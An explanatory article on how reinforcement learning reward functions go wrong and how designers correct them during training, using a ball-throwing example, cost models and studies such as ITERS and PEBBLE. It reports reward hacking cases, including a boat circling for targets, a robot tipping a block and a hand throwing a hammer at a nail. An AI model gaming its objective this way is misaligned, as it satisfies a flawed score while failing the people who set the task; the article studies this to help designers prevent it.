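# Correcting reward functions with live human evaluation during training

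## How a missing reward term shows itself: the agent that ran instead of throwing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment such as a video game, a simulated room or the surroundings of a real robot. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Nobody shows the agent which actions are right. Its behaviour follows from the rule a person writes to set the rewards, often in ways that person did not foresee.

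Training maximises only the score, so a gap in the scoring rule shows up in the agent's behaviour. Designers usually find the gap only after training is complete, then change the rule and start again, so each correction takes another full training run. Live evaluation is quicker because people judge the agent's behaviour during training and use what they see to correct the reward. Whether this can work depends on how such faults arise and how they appear in the agent's behaviour, and a small example illustrates much of both.

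### A ball, a target and two reward terms

Suppose an agent is meant to throw a ball at a target across a room. Its designer gives it 10 points when the ball arrives and takes away 0.1 points for every time step, to discourage dawdling. Eventually the agent succeeds on every attempt by picking up the ball, running across the room and setting the ball down on the target.

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and formally it assigns to each state of the environment a probability for every possible action. The formula that scores the behaviour is the reward function. It has components, or reward terms, and here there are two: the bonus for a hit and the cost per step. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return:

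$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Many algorithms also count later rewards for less, called discounting, because this helps learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is a critical survey of the rewards that researchers have used to train self-driving cars. It leaves discounting out when comparing courses of events, and so do the figures below.

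Neither of the two reward terms depends on throwing, so carrying the ball scores as well as throwing it. The omission is easy to overlook because the designer pictured a throw, as would anyone who heard the task described. DeepMind (2020) noted more generally that a designer who specifies an outcome can easily miss one of its criteria, and that a degenerate solution may then satisfy the rest. Knox and colleagues call this a missing attribute, and they quote Amodei and colleagues' remark that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

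A reward function is misspecified when its highest-scoring behaviour is not what the designer wanted. Scoring highly on such a function through unintended behaviour is usually called reward hacking. Knox and colleagues think this name is unfair, because the agent has correctly optimised a flawed formula. In a well-known case from OpenAI, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored by hitting targets along the course and never finished the race. Irpan (2018) describes another case, from Popov and colleagues, in which a robot arm had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the arm earned reward according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block.

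Once someone notices a gap like this, adding one term may close it. *SkillMimic* (2024) teaches simulated humanoids to play basketball, and one of its tasks is to dribble the ball in a circle around a point. The score is highest when the ball is at the right distance from the centre, so if only distance counted, a ball lying still there would get full marks. The reward function therefore includes a speed factor, which cuts the score to a tenth unless the square of the ball's speed is above 0.5.

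### What running earns and what throwing earns

If a run takes 40 steps and always succeeds, its return is 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 6. A throw takes 5 steps and hits with probability p, so its expected return is 10p − 0.5, which is higher than the run's only when p is above 0.65. A beginner who hits one throw in twenty (p = 0.05) has an expected return of 0 from throwing and 6 from running.

Knox and colleagues turn the same algebra into a test that a designer can apply before any training. They take three courses of events, a bad one A, a safe one B and a good one C, and ask at what probability p the safe course is worth exactly as much as a gamble between the other two:

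$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

For the ball, B is the run (6), C is a throw that hits (9.5) and A is a throw that misses (−0.5), which gives p = 0.65 again. For a car, B is staying parked, C is a trip that reaches its destination and A is a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Nine published driving rewards allowed the calculation, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training. Seven of them gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, though one came from work on a racing game, where the comparison is hardly fair.

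The break-even point also explains how the agent gets stuck running. If a beginner throws in a fraction q of its episodes and runs in the rest, its average return is 6(1 − q). Every extra throw lowers that average, so training pushes q towards zero. The agent learns only from what it has tried, so with q near zero it hardly practises throwing, its hit rate stays at 0.05, and running remains the better choice. But an agent that hit 95% of its throws would score 9 points an episode, 50% more than it gets by running.

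Whether this reward is strictly misspecified depends on the best throw the agent could ever learn. If the target is so far off that practice could never bring the hit rate above 65 per cent, running is the highest-scoring behaviour and the reward is wrong. If practice could bring it to 95 per cent, throwing already scores highest, even with the gap, and the agent is stuck in a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse. Irpan thinks the second situation is much more common in practice and reward hacking proper is the exception.

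The two agents look identical on video but need different repairs. A stuck agent may need only more exploration or some training in throwing, with no change to the reward. Someone who watches the video and concludes that the reward is faulty is making an inference that could be wrong. Running to the target might even be a stage in learning to throw.

### Keeping the thrower behind a line

Suppose the designer draws a line on the floor and subtracts a penalty c whenever the agent crosses it before releasing the ball. A run now returns 6 − c, and throwing returns more when c is larger than 6.5 − 10p. The penalty needed therefore depends on how well the agent currently throws.

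| Hit rate p | Return from throwing | Throwing wins if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 0 |

A value of c = 3 can be too small, even though it is half of what a run earns. With c = 3, throwing earns more than running only when p is above 0.35. A beginner at p = 0.05 still gets 3 from running and 0 from throwing, so it keeps running. For that beginner to prefer throwing, c has to exceed 6.

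A very large penalty can stop the agent from throwing at all. Suppose a beginner stumbles over the line in one wind-up out of ten. With c = 50, an attempted throw then returns 0.5 − 0.5 − 5 = −5 on average, while standing still for a 40-step episode loses only 4 points, so the agent learns to stand still. Knox and colleagues discuss the same danger for cars. If the collision penalty is too large, a learner that drives badly may never move, because that earns it the most reward. They suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Raising the penalty gradually does not work for the ball-throwing agent, because a small early penalty leaves its reliable run in place. That agent needs the heaviest penalty at the start, when its throws are worst.

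The wording of a penalty can also leave a loophole. This penalty applies to crossing the line *before release*, so an agent could drop the ball on the line, step over, pick it up and run on. If that takes three extra steps, the return is 5.7, and throwing beats that only if p reaches 0.62.

Knox and colleagues cite the field's standard textbooks, which advise that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the means to the agent. Adding terms that reward or punish the means, as hints to speed up learning, is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour scores highest without the designer noticing. If the designer only wants the ball to reach the target, a term for staying behind the line is such a hint, and a poor one, because running was a good solution. But a throw from behind the line is part of the outcome if the designer is building a throwing machine, and then the term belongs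 in the reward. We can't work out which of the two the designer meant from the reward calculations.

Some designers penalise time instead of using a line. *Learning to Throw* (2026) concerns a four-rotor drone that throws a payload hanging from a cable at a target on the ground. A constant penalty for each step spent carrying the payload pushes the policy to throw rather than hover forever. In the ball example, with a step penalty of s in place of 0.1, the two behaviours break even at p = 1 − 3.5s. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.65 to 0.30, and the beginner, at p = 0.05, prefers throwing once s exceeds about 0.27.

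A harsher kind of penalty cancels the reward. *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (2026) scores a throw at 1 if the object lands in the goal box, and at 0 if it has moved an obstacle, whether or not it landed. Every other throw scores r = ρ − σ, with

$$\rho = 0.9e^{-100d_g^2} + 0.1e^{-2d_g^2}, \qquad \sigma = 1 - e^{-10d_r^2}$$

Here d_g is the distance to the goal, and σ is a penalty that applies only when the object ends up further from the goal than it started. The first term of ρ matters only very near the goal. The second still gives about 0.06 at a distance of 0.5, so an agent that throws badly has a reward to improve on. For the runner, cancelling the bonus is the same as setting c = 10, and a run across the line then returns −4.

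Because σ can push r below zero, this formula gives a wild throw in the wrong direction a lower score than the same throw with an obstacle knocked over on the way. In theory, a robot that throws badly enough can therefore increase its reward by hitting an obstacle.

A hard constraint replaces the penalty c for crossing the line by ending the episode as soon as the agent crosses. The agent can no longer reach the target by running, so there is no c to tune. But ending the episode also prevents further penalties. If the line is two steps away, walking over it returns −0.2. An agent with a hit rate below 0.03 does worse than that by throwing, so its best policy is to walk over the line immediately.

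Irpan heard of a similar case from a colleague, whose agent had to navigate a room. Episodes ended when the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward was scarce, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Irpan had not seen a video of this, but it is exactly what these rewards would lead one to expect. The fix is to penalise the forbidden ending more than an honest attempt that fails, and the quadrotor's reward function includes a constant penalty for bad endings. However, the designer must then choose the size of the penalty. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, works on a more direct approach, constrained optimisation, in which the designer sets a limit, such as going out of bounds in at most one episode in a hundred, and the training algorithm finds the penalty weight that enforces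 it.

The designer can also make the unwanted behavior physically impossible. *Curriculum Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay for Sequential Object Manipulation Tasks* (Manela and Biess, 2020) uses simulated throwing tasks in which the hand has a bounded workspace and the targets lie in a separate region, with a wall between the two in one version. The agent gets 0 on success and −1 otherwise. Because the hand cannot carry the ball to a target outside its workspace, the reward needs no penalty for carrying it there.

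Confining the agent removes the easy successes along with the shortcut. An agent that never hits the target receives −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Manela and Biess needed two techniques to get round this. One treats the place where the ball landed as though it had been the target, so the agent can learn from misses too. The other is a curriculum in which the agent first learns to bring its hand to the ball, then moves on to throwing when its success rate averages 90 per cent.

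Adding a barrier can also leave a loophole. *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani, 2019) describes a simulated robot arm that had to get a box to a target beyond its reach, behind a wall 3 centimetres high or a shallow ditch. The arm lost a point for every time step until the box reached the target. The researchers expected it to throw the box, but it learned to punch the box against the table so that it bounced over the barrier. This worked because the box was elastic, although elasticity was not among the quantities the policy could observe. Punching was quicker to learn than throwing, which takes more skill with the gripper.

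With more training, the arm also learned to grab and throw the box, which often earned more reward, but it kept using the punch as well. When Vargas and colleagues allowed targets on the near side of the wall, the arm moved the box there directly, much as the runner does. They saw the punch as creative and were pleased with it, but a designer working with a fragile parcel would have called it reward hacking.

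### Faults in a robot that throws

Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) describe a throwing robot and its faults in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*. The robot is a 60-kilogram four-legged machine with an arm on its back and a small bucket at the end of the arm. Its task is to throw a 100-gram ball as far as it can. The team trained it in simulation, in episodes with three phases: 2.5 seconds of set-up, a one-second throw, and a period for settling down afterwards. Each phase has its own reward. During the throw, the reward is 20 times the ball's forward speed plus 20 times its upward speed, minus a small penalty for sideways speed.

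This formula does not strictly require a throw either. A robot that trotted forward at 2 metres a second with the ball in its bucket would earn 40 per step. But the real robot threw the ball about 20 metres, which takes a launch speed of roughly 10 metres a second forward and the same upward, worth about 400 per step. The phase lasts only a second, so a runner cannot make up the difference by running for longer. Because the formula rewards speed rather than arrival, which the imaginary designer rewarded, running earns much less than throwing even without a line on the floor.

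The robot also sometimes learned to lean during the set-up, and it would eventually have fallen over if the throwing phase had not begun in time. The throw always did begin in time because the timetable was fixed, so leaning did not reduce its reward. Fey and colleagues changed the transitions between phases. The robot now stays in a phase with a probability of 0.3, and some episodes begin in the settling phase, so that it also practises standing still.

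The second fault was that the robot repeated its throwing motion several times. It cannot sense whether a 100-gram ball is still in the bucket, so it could not detect that it had already thrown. To address this, Fey and colleagues gave the policy an extra observation, a timer that runs from 0 to 1 during the throwing phase.

Neither repair changed the reward terms. The first fixed a problem with the schedule, and the second fixed a problem with what the robot could sense. Adding a "throw only once" penalty in response to the repeated throws would have punished the robot for something it could not perceive. The same team did change the reward in a weight-lifting task, where the reward was at fault, by adding a penalty for bending the wrist to avoid damaging the arm.

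### The ordinary design loop

Designers mostly arrive at their rewards by trial and error. They propose a reward function, train an agent on it, inspect the behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. Language models can now run this loop too, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes. Research papers seldom mention this process. Roy observes that most studies use established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, so many researchers never have to design one, whereas in a real application the choice of reward strongly affects whether the project succeeds.

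Knox and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published work on self-driving cars and asked how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the terms or their weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Eight is a small sample, but a later survey had a similar result. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent had designed it by trial and error.

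Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 time steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, which consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53 per cent handed in a final one whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid.

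The usual cause was that participants chose rewards without considering how they add up over an episode. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four situations from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems reasonable for a halfway stage. Over 200 steps, though, the agent could earn as much as 60 points by staying at the water and drinking, and its best policy was to do that and never go for the food. In the ball example, a designer who thinks three points is a large penalty for crossing a line makes the same kind of mistake.

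A subtler problem with trial and error is that a reward tuned on one training set-up may suit only that set-up. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions in the grid world by how well the resulting agents did at the real task, then ranked them again after changing only the learning algorithm's discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Knox and colleagues suspect a related problem with training time, since designers probably train for longer on the reward they choose than on the candidates they tried, and so see what it produces at that length only after choosing it.

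They think a designer may legitimately change the reward when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's own idea of the task, but only as far as the new idea requires. The agent that ran instead of throwing fits this case well. A designer sees it carry the ball across the room, realises that throwing was part of the task all along, and adds that to the reward.

Even a well-founded revision to a reward function can fail to produce the intended behavior. Irpan recounts a story from a researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand that had to hammer in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail went in, and the robot punched it in with its limbs. The team added a reward term for picking up the hammer. After retraining, the robot picked up the hammer but threw it at the nail.

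### Three responses to a fault

That team used the ordinary method, called *finish and revise* here, in which the designer trains to the end, inspects the result, changes the reward and trains again. Live evaluation allows two other methods. Under *stop and restart*, the designer ends the run as soon as a fault is visible, changes the reward and trains a new policy from scratch. Under *edit and continue*, the designer changes the reward during the run and keeps training the same policy.

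Suppose a designer goes through four versions of the reward, about as many as the participants in the grid-world study. Finish and revise then takes roughly four full training runs. If each fault is visible after a tenth of a run, stop and restart takes 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.3 runs. Edit and continue takes at least one run, and more if the policy has learned behavior to unlearn. When faults show early, nearly all of the saving therefore comes from looking early, and keeping the half-trained policy adds little. When faults show only after four fifths of a run, stop and restart takes 3.4 runs, and the case for keeping the policy is much stronger.

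A policy that continues training also responds differently to a penalty than a new one does. Adding a penalty of c = 3 partway through training doesn't change the trained runner's behaviour, because it runs flawlessly and throws badly, so a run still returns 3 and a throw returns 0. A new agent with the same reward function hasn't learned either skill. If its runs reach the target three times in ten, they return 3 − 4 − 3 = −4 on average, while a beginner's throw returns 0, so the agent has an incentive to practise throwing.

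## The case for editing the reward while training continues

A designer would have to anticipate every way the agent might earn points to write a complete reward function in advance. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that in complex applications this means foreseeing every obstacle the agent could meet and deciding beforehand how to trade one goal against another. Designers can't do that, so they work by trial and error. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suspect that this process is slow and ad hoc, and that it requires expertise that many specialists in the task lack.

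It is much easier to spot a fault than to foresee it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. A reward for good driving is hard to write down, but anyone can see that a car is going too fast.

Editing the reward while training continues relies on faults showing early and on the agent reusing skills it has already learned. If an agent is meant to throw a ball to a target but will end up carrying it there, it is probably carrying the ball, clumsily, long before the run ends. By then it can also find the ball, pick it up and keep its balance, which it needs to do for throwing too. Restarting would discard these skills along with the bad habit.

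### What each fault costs in time

Suppose a full training run takes T hours and the designer has to correct k faults, one after another. Each becomes visible after t hours of training progress. The total time is then T plus the time lost on each fault. If the designer edits the reward and continues training, that loss is u, the time the policy takes to recover from the edit.

| Method | Lost per fault | Total | With T = 10, k = 3, t = 1 |
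|---|---|---|---|
| Finish and revise | T | (k + 1)T | 40 hours |
| Stop and restart | t | kt + T | 13 hours |
| Edit and continue | u | T + ku | 10 + 3u hours |

Most of the saving, 27 hours, again comes from looking early. Keeping the policy saves at most 3 more hours, and only if u is less than t. If each edit takes an hour and a half, editing and continuing takes 14.5 hours, and starting again would have been faster.

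With t = 8, stop and restart takes 34 hours, while edit and continue still takes 10 + 3u.

Edit and continue takes longer if the designer also wants to know that the final reward function works by itself. Stop and restart already tests this, because its last run trains a new policy on the final reward alone. A policy trained through three edits has learned from four different rewards, so the designer needs a confirming run from scratch, which adds another T and brings the total to 20 + 3u hours. With t = 1, that is slower than restarting even if the edits take no time. With t = 8, it is faster as long as u is below about 4 hours 40 minutes. In general, edit and continue with a confirming run is faster only when u is less than t − T/k.

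The model leaves out the hours a person spends watching, as well as false alarms, in which the designer corrects a problem that would have gone away by itself. A false alarm wastes t under stop and restart and u under edit and continue, so a small u also limits the waste from false alarms.

Correcting a reward function still usually requires a full training run, even when programs do the designing. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes two automated reward design systems, Eureka and RDA, that train a policy in full for every candidate reward, so each evaluation takes a lot of compute.

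### What an edit does inside the learner

The size of u depends on what the learner carries over from before the edit. Many learners keep past experience in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on random samples from it. Each entry records a state, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the next state. Changing the reward function does not change these entries. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent has taken 10,000 since the edit, 99 per cent of the samples still carry the old reward, and training continues to reinforce the behaviour the designer wanted to stop.

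The remedy is to rescore the whole buffer. *PEBBLE* (2021) repeatedly updates the reward from human preferences during training and rescores every entry after each update. Rescoring significantly improved performance over ten runs on a simulated four-legged walker. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried the reverse, leaving a batch of stored experience with its original all-zero rewards, and performance suffered.

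If the reward is a written formula, the designer can rescore old buffer entries by running the new formula over them, as long as they contain what it needs. A penalty for carrying the ball over a line requires each entry to show where the agent was and whether it still held the ball, which a single camera image might not show. If the edit ends the episode at the line instead, the designer also has to mark each stored crossing as an ending. Otherwise the learner will keep crediting the crossing with the points that used to follow it.

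On-policy learners train only on experience from the current policy and then discard it, so they have no old experience to rescore when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues chose such learners in 2017 because the reward changed during training. However, on-policy learners need much more experience than learners that reuse old experience.

Most learners of either kind also keep value estimates, which go out of date as well. In a common version, Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

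$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Rescoring corrects r, but the second part of the formula is still an old estimate. The correction therefore spreads backwards one step at a time. Suppose the agent turns towards the line 30 steps before it crosses. A new penalty first changes the estimate for the crossing, and needs about 30 further rounds of updates to reach the estimate for the turn. Until then, turning towards the line still looks as good as it did before the edit.

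Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) warn in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* that a sudden change to the reward may shift the value estimates so far that the policy becomes unstable. The designer can avoid this by raising the weight of a new term gradually, but raising it too slowly wastes computing time.

Part of the problem disappears if the learner keeps a separate value estimate for each reward term, as MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic propose in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They use the estimates to find design faults, for example by measuring how strongly each term influences the agent's decisions. Their modified algorithm performed about as well as the original. Keeping separate estimates should also reduce the computation needed to edit the reward. For a given policy, the value of a weighted sum of terms is the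 weighted sum of their values, so when the designer changes a weight, the learner can calculate the new total value immediately. It needs a new estimate only when the designer adds a term.

Rescoring and better bookkeeping cannot supply experience the agent never had. An agent that has settled on running fills its buffer with runs. After rescoring, it can learn from those entries that running earns less than before, but it can learn almost nothing about throwing. The designer may have to make the agent's actions more random for a while, which lowers its performance and adds to u. *PEBBLE* addresses this by adding a phase before the main training that rewards the agent for reaching as many different states as possible. This phase sped up learning and improved the final result.

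Experience collected under an earlier reward can still save training time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) trained racing-game agents twice on each of five final reward functions, with and without the replay buffer from the previous version of the reward. The old buffer was quite helpful in the early stages, but the agents ended up driving in much the same way. The time model only requires the buffer to save time, so this result is enough.

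### Edits that change the best behaviour and edits that do not

Some edits only help the agent to learn faster, while others change which behaviour scores highest. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact form of the harmless ones. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for every move from s to s':

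$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The change then leaves the set of optimal policies the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra term without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards add up to

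$$\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential at the end of an episode is zero by convention, so every episode that starts in the same state receives the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The ranking of policies therefore does not change.

Other kinds of bonus can reward an agent for going round in a loop. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes an agent that drove in circles because of a badly shaped reward. If an agent gets a bonus for approaching the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect the bonus again on every lap. A potential-based bonus adds up to zero over a full lap.

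For the ball-throwing agent, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance between the ball and the target. Early in training, this gives the agent some credit for a throw that lands close. But a successful run and a successful throw both end with the ball on the target, so both earn the same total from the hint, and it cannot make throwing the better choice.

The penalty for carrying the ball across the line on the floor is different. To turn it into a potential, the designer would set Φ to −c in every state after the crossing and to 0 everywhere else. The agent would then lose c at the line and get it back when the episode ended. The real penalty is never returned, so it can make throwing score higher than running.

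When an edit has the potential form, the new value of every action is the old one minus Φ(s). The designer can make that subtraction at once, so u can be close to zero. But an edit of this form doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, so it can't repair a misspecified reward, though it can help an agent that is stuck in a local optimum. A designer who can't tell whether the agent is stuck or the reward is wrong could reasonably try a potential-based hint first. If the agent then starts throwing, the reward probably needed no repair.

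Hints that change during training have a long history. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Laud and DeJong, 2002) compared no hints, fixed hints and changing hints for teaching a simulated walker, and found that changing hints could greatly improve learning in the right conditions. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) includes a method in which a teacher keeps adapting the reward to the learner's current policy. However, that teacher already knows the optimal policy, while a designer who has just discovered a missing term has only a rough idea of it.

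### Adding terms to a policy that already works

The best evidence that a policy can survive a change of reward comes from Freitag and colleagues. They divided the reward into a part for the task and a part for manner, such as moving smoothly or using little effort, and combined them with a weight w:

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{manner}}$$

In the first phase w is 0, so the agent learns only the task. When its task reward stops improving, a program raises w to its final value and the same policy continues training. The replay buffer stores the two parts of the reward separately, so the learner can rescore old entries for any w. Freitag and colleagues found that reusing entries this way was critical for stable training.

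These agents did better than others that had trained on the full reward from the start. On four robot-arm tasks, with w = 0.25, they succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for the others. For a mobile robot, the success rates were 65.8 and 52.4 per cent. On twelve simulated movement tasks, the average full reward was 0.690 rather than 0.637, and the task part was 0.594 rather than 0.419. The gains were largest where the agent could learn the task but the other reward terms discouraged exploration. If an agent is penalised for jerky movement before it has learned the task, it may score best by hardly moving. Once it can do the task, it can respond to the same penalty by moving more smoothly.

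In these experiments, adding a term late often worked better than including it from the start, a stronger result than the case for edit and continue requires. But Freitag and colleagues knew all the terms in advance, so they were not reacting to a surprise. Their new terms were also meant to make the agent do the same task more gracefully. They suggest that this overlap between the old and new rewards may make a sudden change easier for the agent to adapt to than a switch between unrelated tasks. A penalty for crossing the line removes the reward for the main thing the runner has learned, so it is a harder test than any of theirs.

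*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that even with gentle additions to the reward, a policy that had succeeded in the first phase got worse in the second in some environments.

### ITERS: correcting a reward by marking bad behaviour

Gajcin and colleagues built ITERS (iterative reward shaping) for the harder case, in which the person's judgement contradicts the reward. It trains an agent on a possibly faulty reward function for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, then shows a person the ten episodes that score highest under the current reward. The person marks where any unwanted behaviour starts and stops. Training then resumes with a penalty for similar behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied or a set number of rounds have passed.

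The person can also explain what was wrong with the marked stretch. They may point to a feature of the state, such as a car's speed, or to an action, such as changing lanes. They may also give a short rule, for instance that the speed changed more than a certain number of times.

One marked stretch is very little for a neural network to learn from, so ITERS uses the explanation to make 10,000 variants of the stretch. It keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest. If the person objected to four turns in a row, every variant contains those four turns, but the agent's position and the goal's location vary. When the important feature is a continuous quantity, ITERS adds a little random noise to it. When the explanation is a rule, ITERS generates random stretches that satisfy it.

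A network, R_s, then learns to predict how many times the person has marked a given stretch of behaviour. Its training data start with episodes from an agent fully trained on the faulty reward, all with a count of zero. ITERS adds the variants with a count of one, and raises the count whenever the person marks the same behaviour again. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, R_s(\text{the last few states and actions})$$

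where R_env is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the correction. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but it describes the second term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the term has to be subtracted.

One difficulty with written penalties is guessing how large they should be. Under this arrangement, if the behaviour persists, the person marks it again and the penalty grows.

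Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS in three environments, leaving one cost out of the reward in each.

| Environment | Missing cost | Behaviour marked | Best λ | Rounds | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 50 | 3 |
| Four-lane highway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 50 | 123.33 |
| Shop inventory | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 30 | 4.34 |

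In the grid, the agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward. Turning carried no penalty, and the agent learned only to turn on the spot. In the inventory task, it bought stock each day for two weeks to meet a random demand that averaged 30 items. With the best λ, the agent trained with ITERS performed about as well in both tasks as one trained from scratch on the true reward. On the highway, the missing penalty hardly affected the total score, so the researchers compared lane changes. These fell to the number made by the agent trained on the true reward.

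The result depended on λ. With a weak correction, the agent did not reach that level in the rounds available. In the grid, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 also slowed learning, probably because the stronger penalty discouraged good behaviour as well.

A program, rather than a real person, gave the feedback. It marked every stretch that met the condition in the table, except in the grid, where it marked at most one per round, and it always attached the right explanation. Its feedback had no oversights or inconsistencies. Gajcin and colleagues left a study with users for later work and ran each setting with only three random seeds.

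The study measures the user's effort by counting marks, which leaves out the work of watching episodes to find them. To make 123 marks over 50 rounds, a person would have to watch ten episodes in each round, or 500 in total. In the grid, the same 500 episodes would produce three marks.

ITERS also takes longer than the time model predicts. The agent that supplies the first training data for R_s has already trained for a full run on the faulty reward, which adds another T before the correction starts. The researchers also tried three or four values of λ in each environment to find a suitable one. They did not measure whether resuming the half-trained policy was quicker than restarting, so their results show that a correction during training can work but do not establish the size of u.

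Some users may not need the network. Anyone who can write the rule that more than five orders a week is too many could put that rule directly into the reward function. ITERS is more useful to people who can point to what they dislike but can't turn it into a formula.

### What people correct in recent systems

OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, went through many changes during a single ten-month run. Recent systems tend to keep the person's corrections separate from the continuing policy.

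*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has a similar aim to ITERS. Its method learns a correction to add to the written reward, using preferences between pairs of episodes, one from an agent trained on the faulty reward and one from a reference policy. The method favors corrections that leave the written reward unchanged on pairs it already ranks correctly and lower the score of the worse episode in pairs it ranks wrongly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on simulated lockdown rules, insulin doses, highway traffic and a grid of tomato plants. After two corrections it did much better than every rival method except in the traffic task, where it matched one of them. The preferences were simulated here too, and the method resets the policy's weights at every correction, so nothing the agent learned from the faulty reward carries over.

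Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reset the weights to those of the reference policy in three of the tasks. In the tomato grid they used random weights instead, because an agent that started from the reference policy did not hack the faulty reward. When training continues after an edit, a fault that remains in the reward can therefore go unnoticed because the policy already behaves well.

In *ARM-FM* (2025), a person can help a language model write a reward as a small diagram of stages, with points for moving between them. In one environment, the person asked for a missing transition for a loss of progress. In another, the person rescaled some of the values so that the agent would not get stuck. Someone watching a live training run might make the same kinds of edit, but people made these while the model was generating the reward, not during training.

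*PAKT* (2026) keeps training going while an operator corrects a real robot. When the robot does something unsafe or clumsy, the operator holds down a button and guides it by hand or with a controller. The learner adds the corrected movements to its stored experience and continues without a reset. However, the operator corrects the robot's actions, not the reward, which still comes from a classifier that recognises success. If the classifier rewarded the wrong thing, the operator would have to keep intervening.

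*MENTOR* (2025), which trains language models to use software tools, monitored the separate parts of the reward throughout training and changed their weights when one part dominated the others or the model's tool use became erratic. Because each set of reward weights needed a full training run, this was probably closer to stopping and restarting than to editing the reward while training continued.

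In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025), a human expert adjusted the reward weights for a racing game. The expert saw summary statistics but no video, and a new agent was trained to convergence after each change. The first agent completed none of its laps. The success rate rose to 13.6, 66.0, 86.8 and 93.6 per cent over the next four versions, then fell to 26.0 per cent after the expert made one more change.

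A language model doing the same job made smaller changes and reached 80.4 per cent without a collapse of that size. The expert's last change did no lasting harm because the previous agent still existed. Someone who made the same change mid-run, without first saving the policy, might have lost the best driving agent of the series.

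## The case for letting live human judgements serve as the reward

Most of the corrections described so far ended in a written rule or a new weight. A more radical approach drops the written terms and uses people's judgements as the reward. This can work when people recognise good behaviour but can't specify what makes it good. A person who sees the agent carry the ball across the room disapproves, and that disapproval supplies the missing term, even if nobody could say what the term was.

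The obstacle to using human judgements directly as the reward is the time they take. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. A practical method has to train the agent with few judgements, and how it does so depends on how its designers interpret a judgement.

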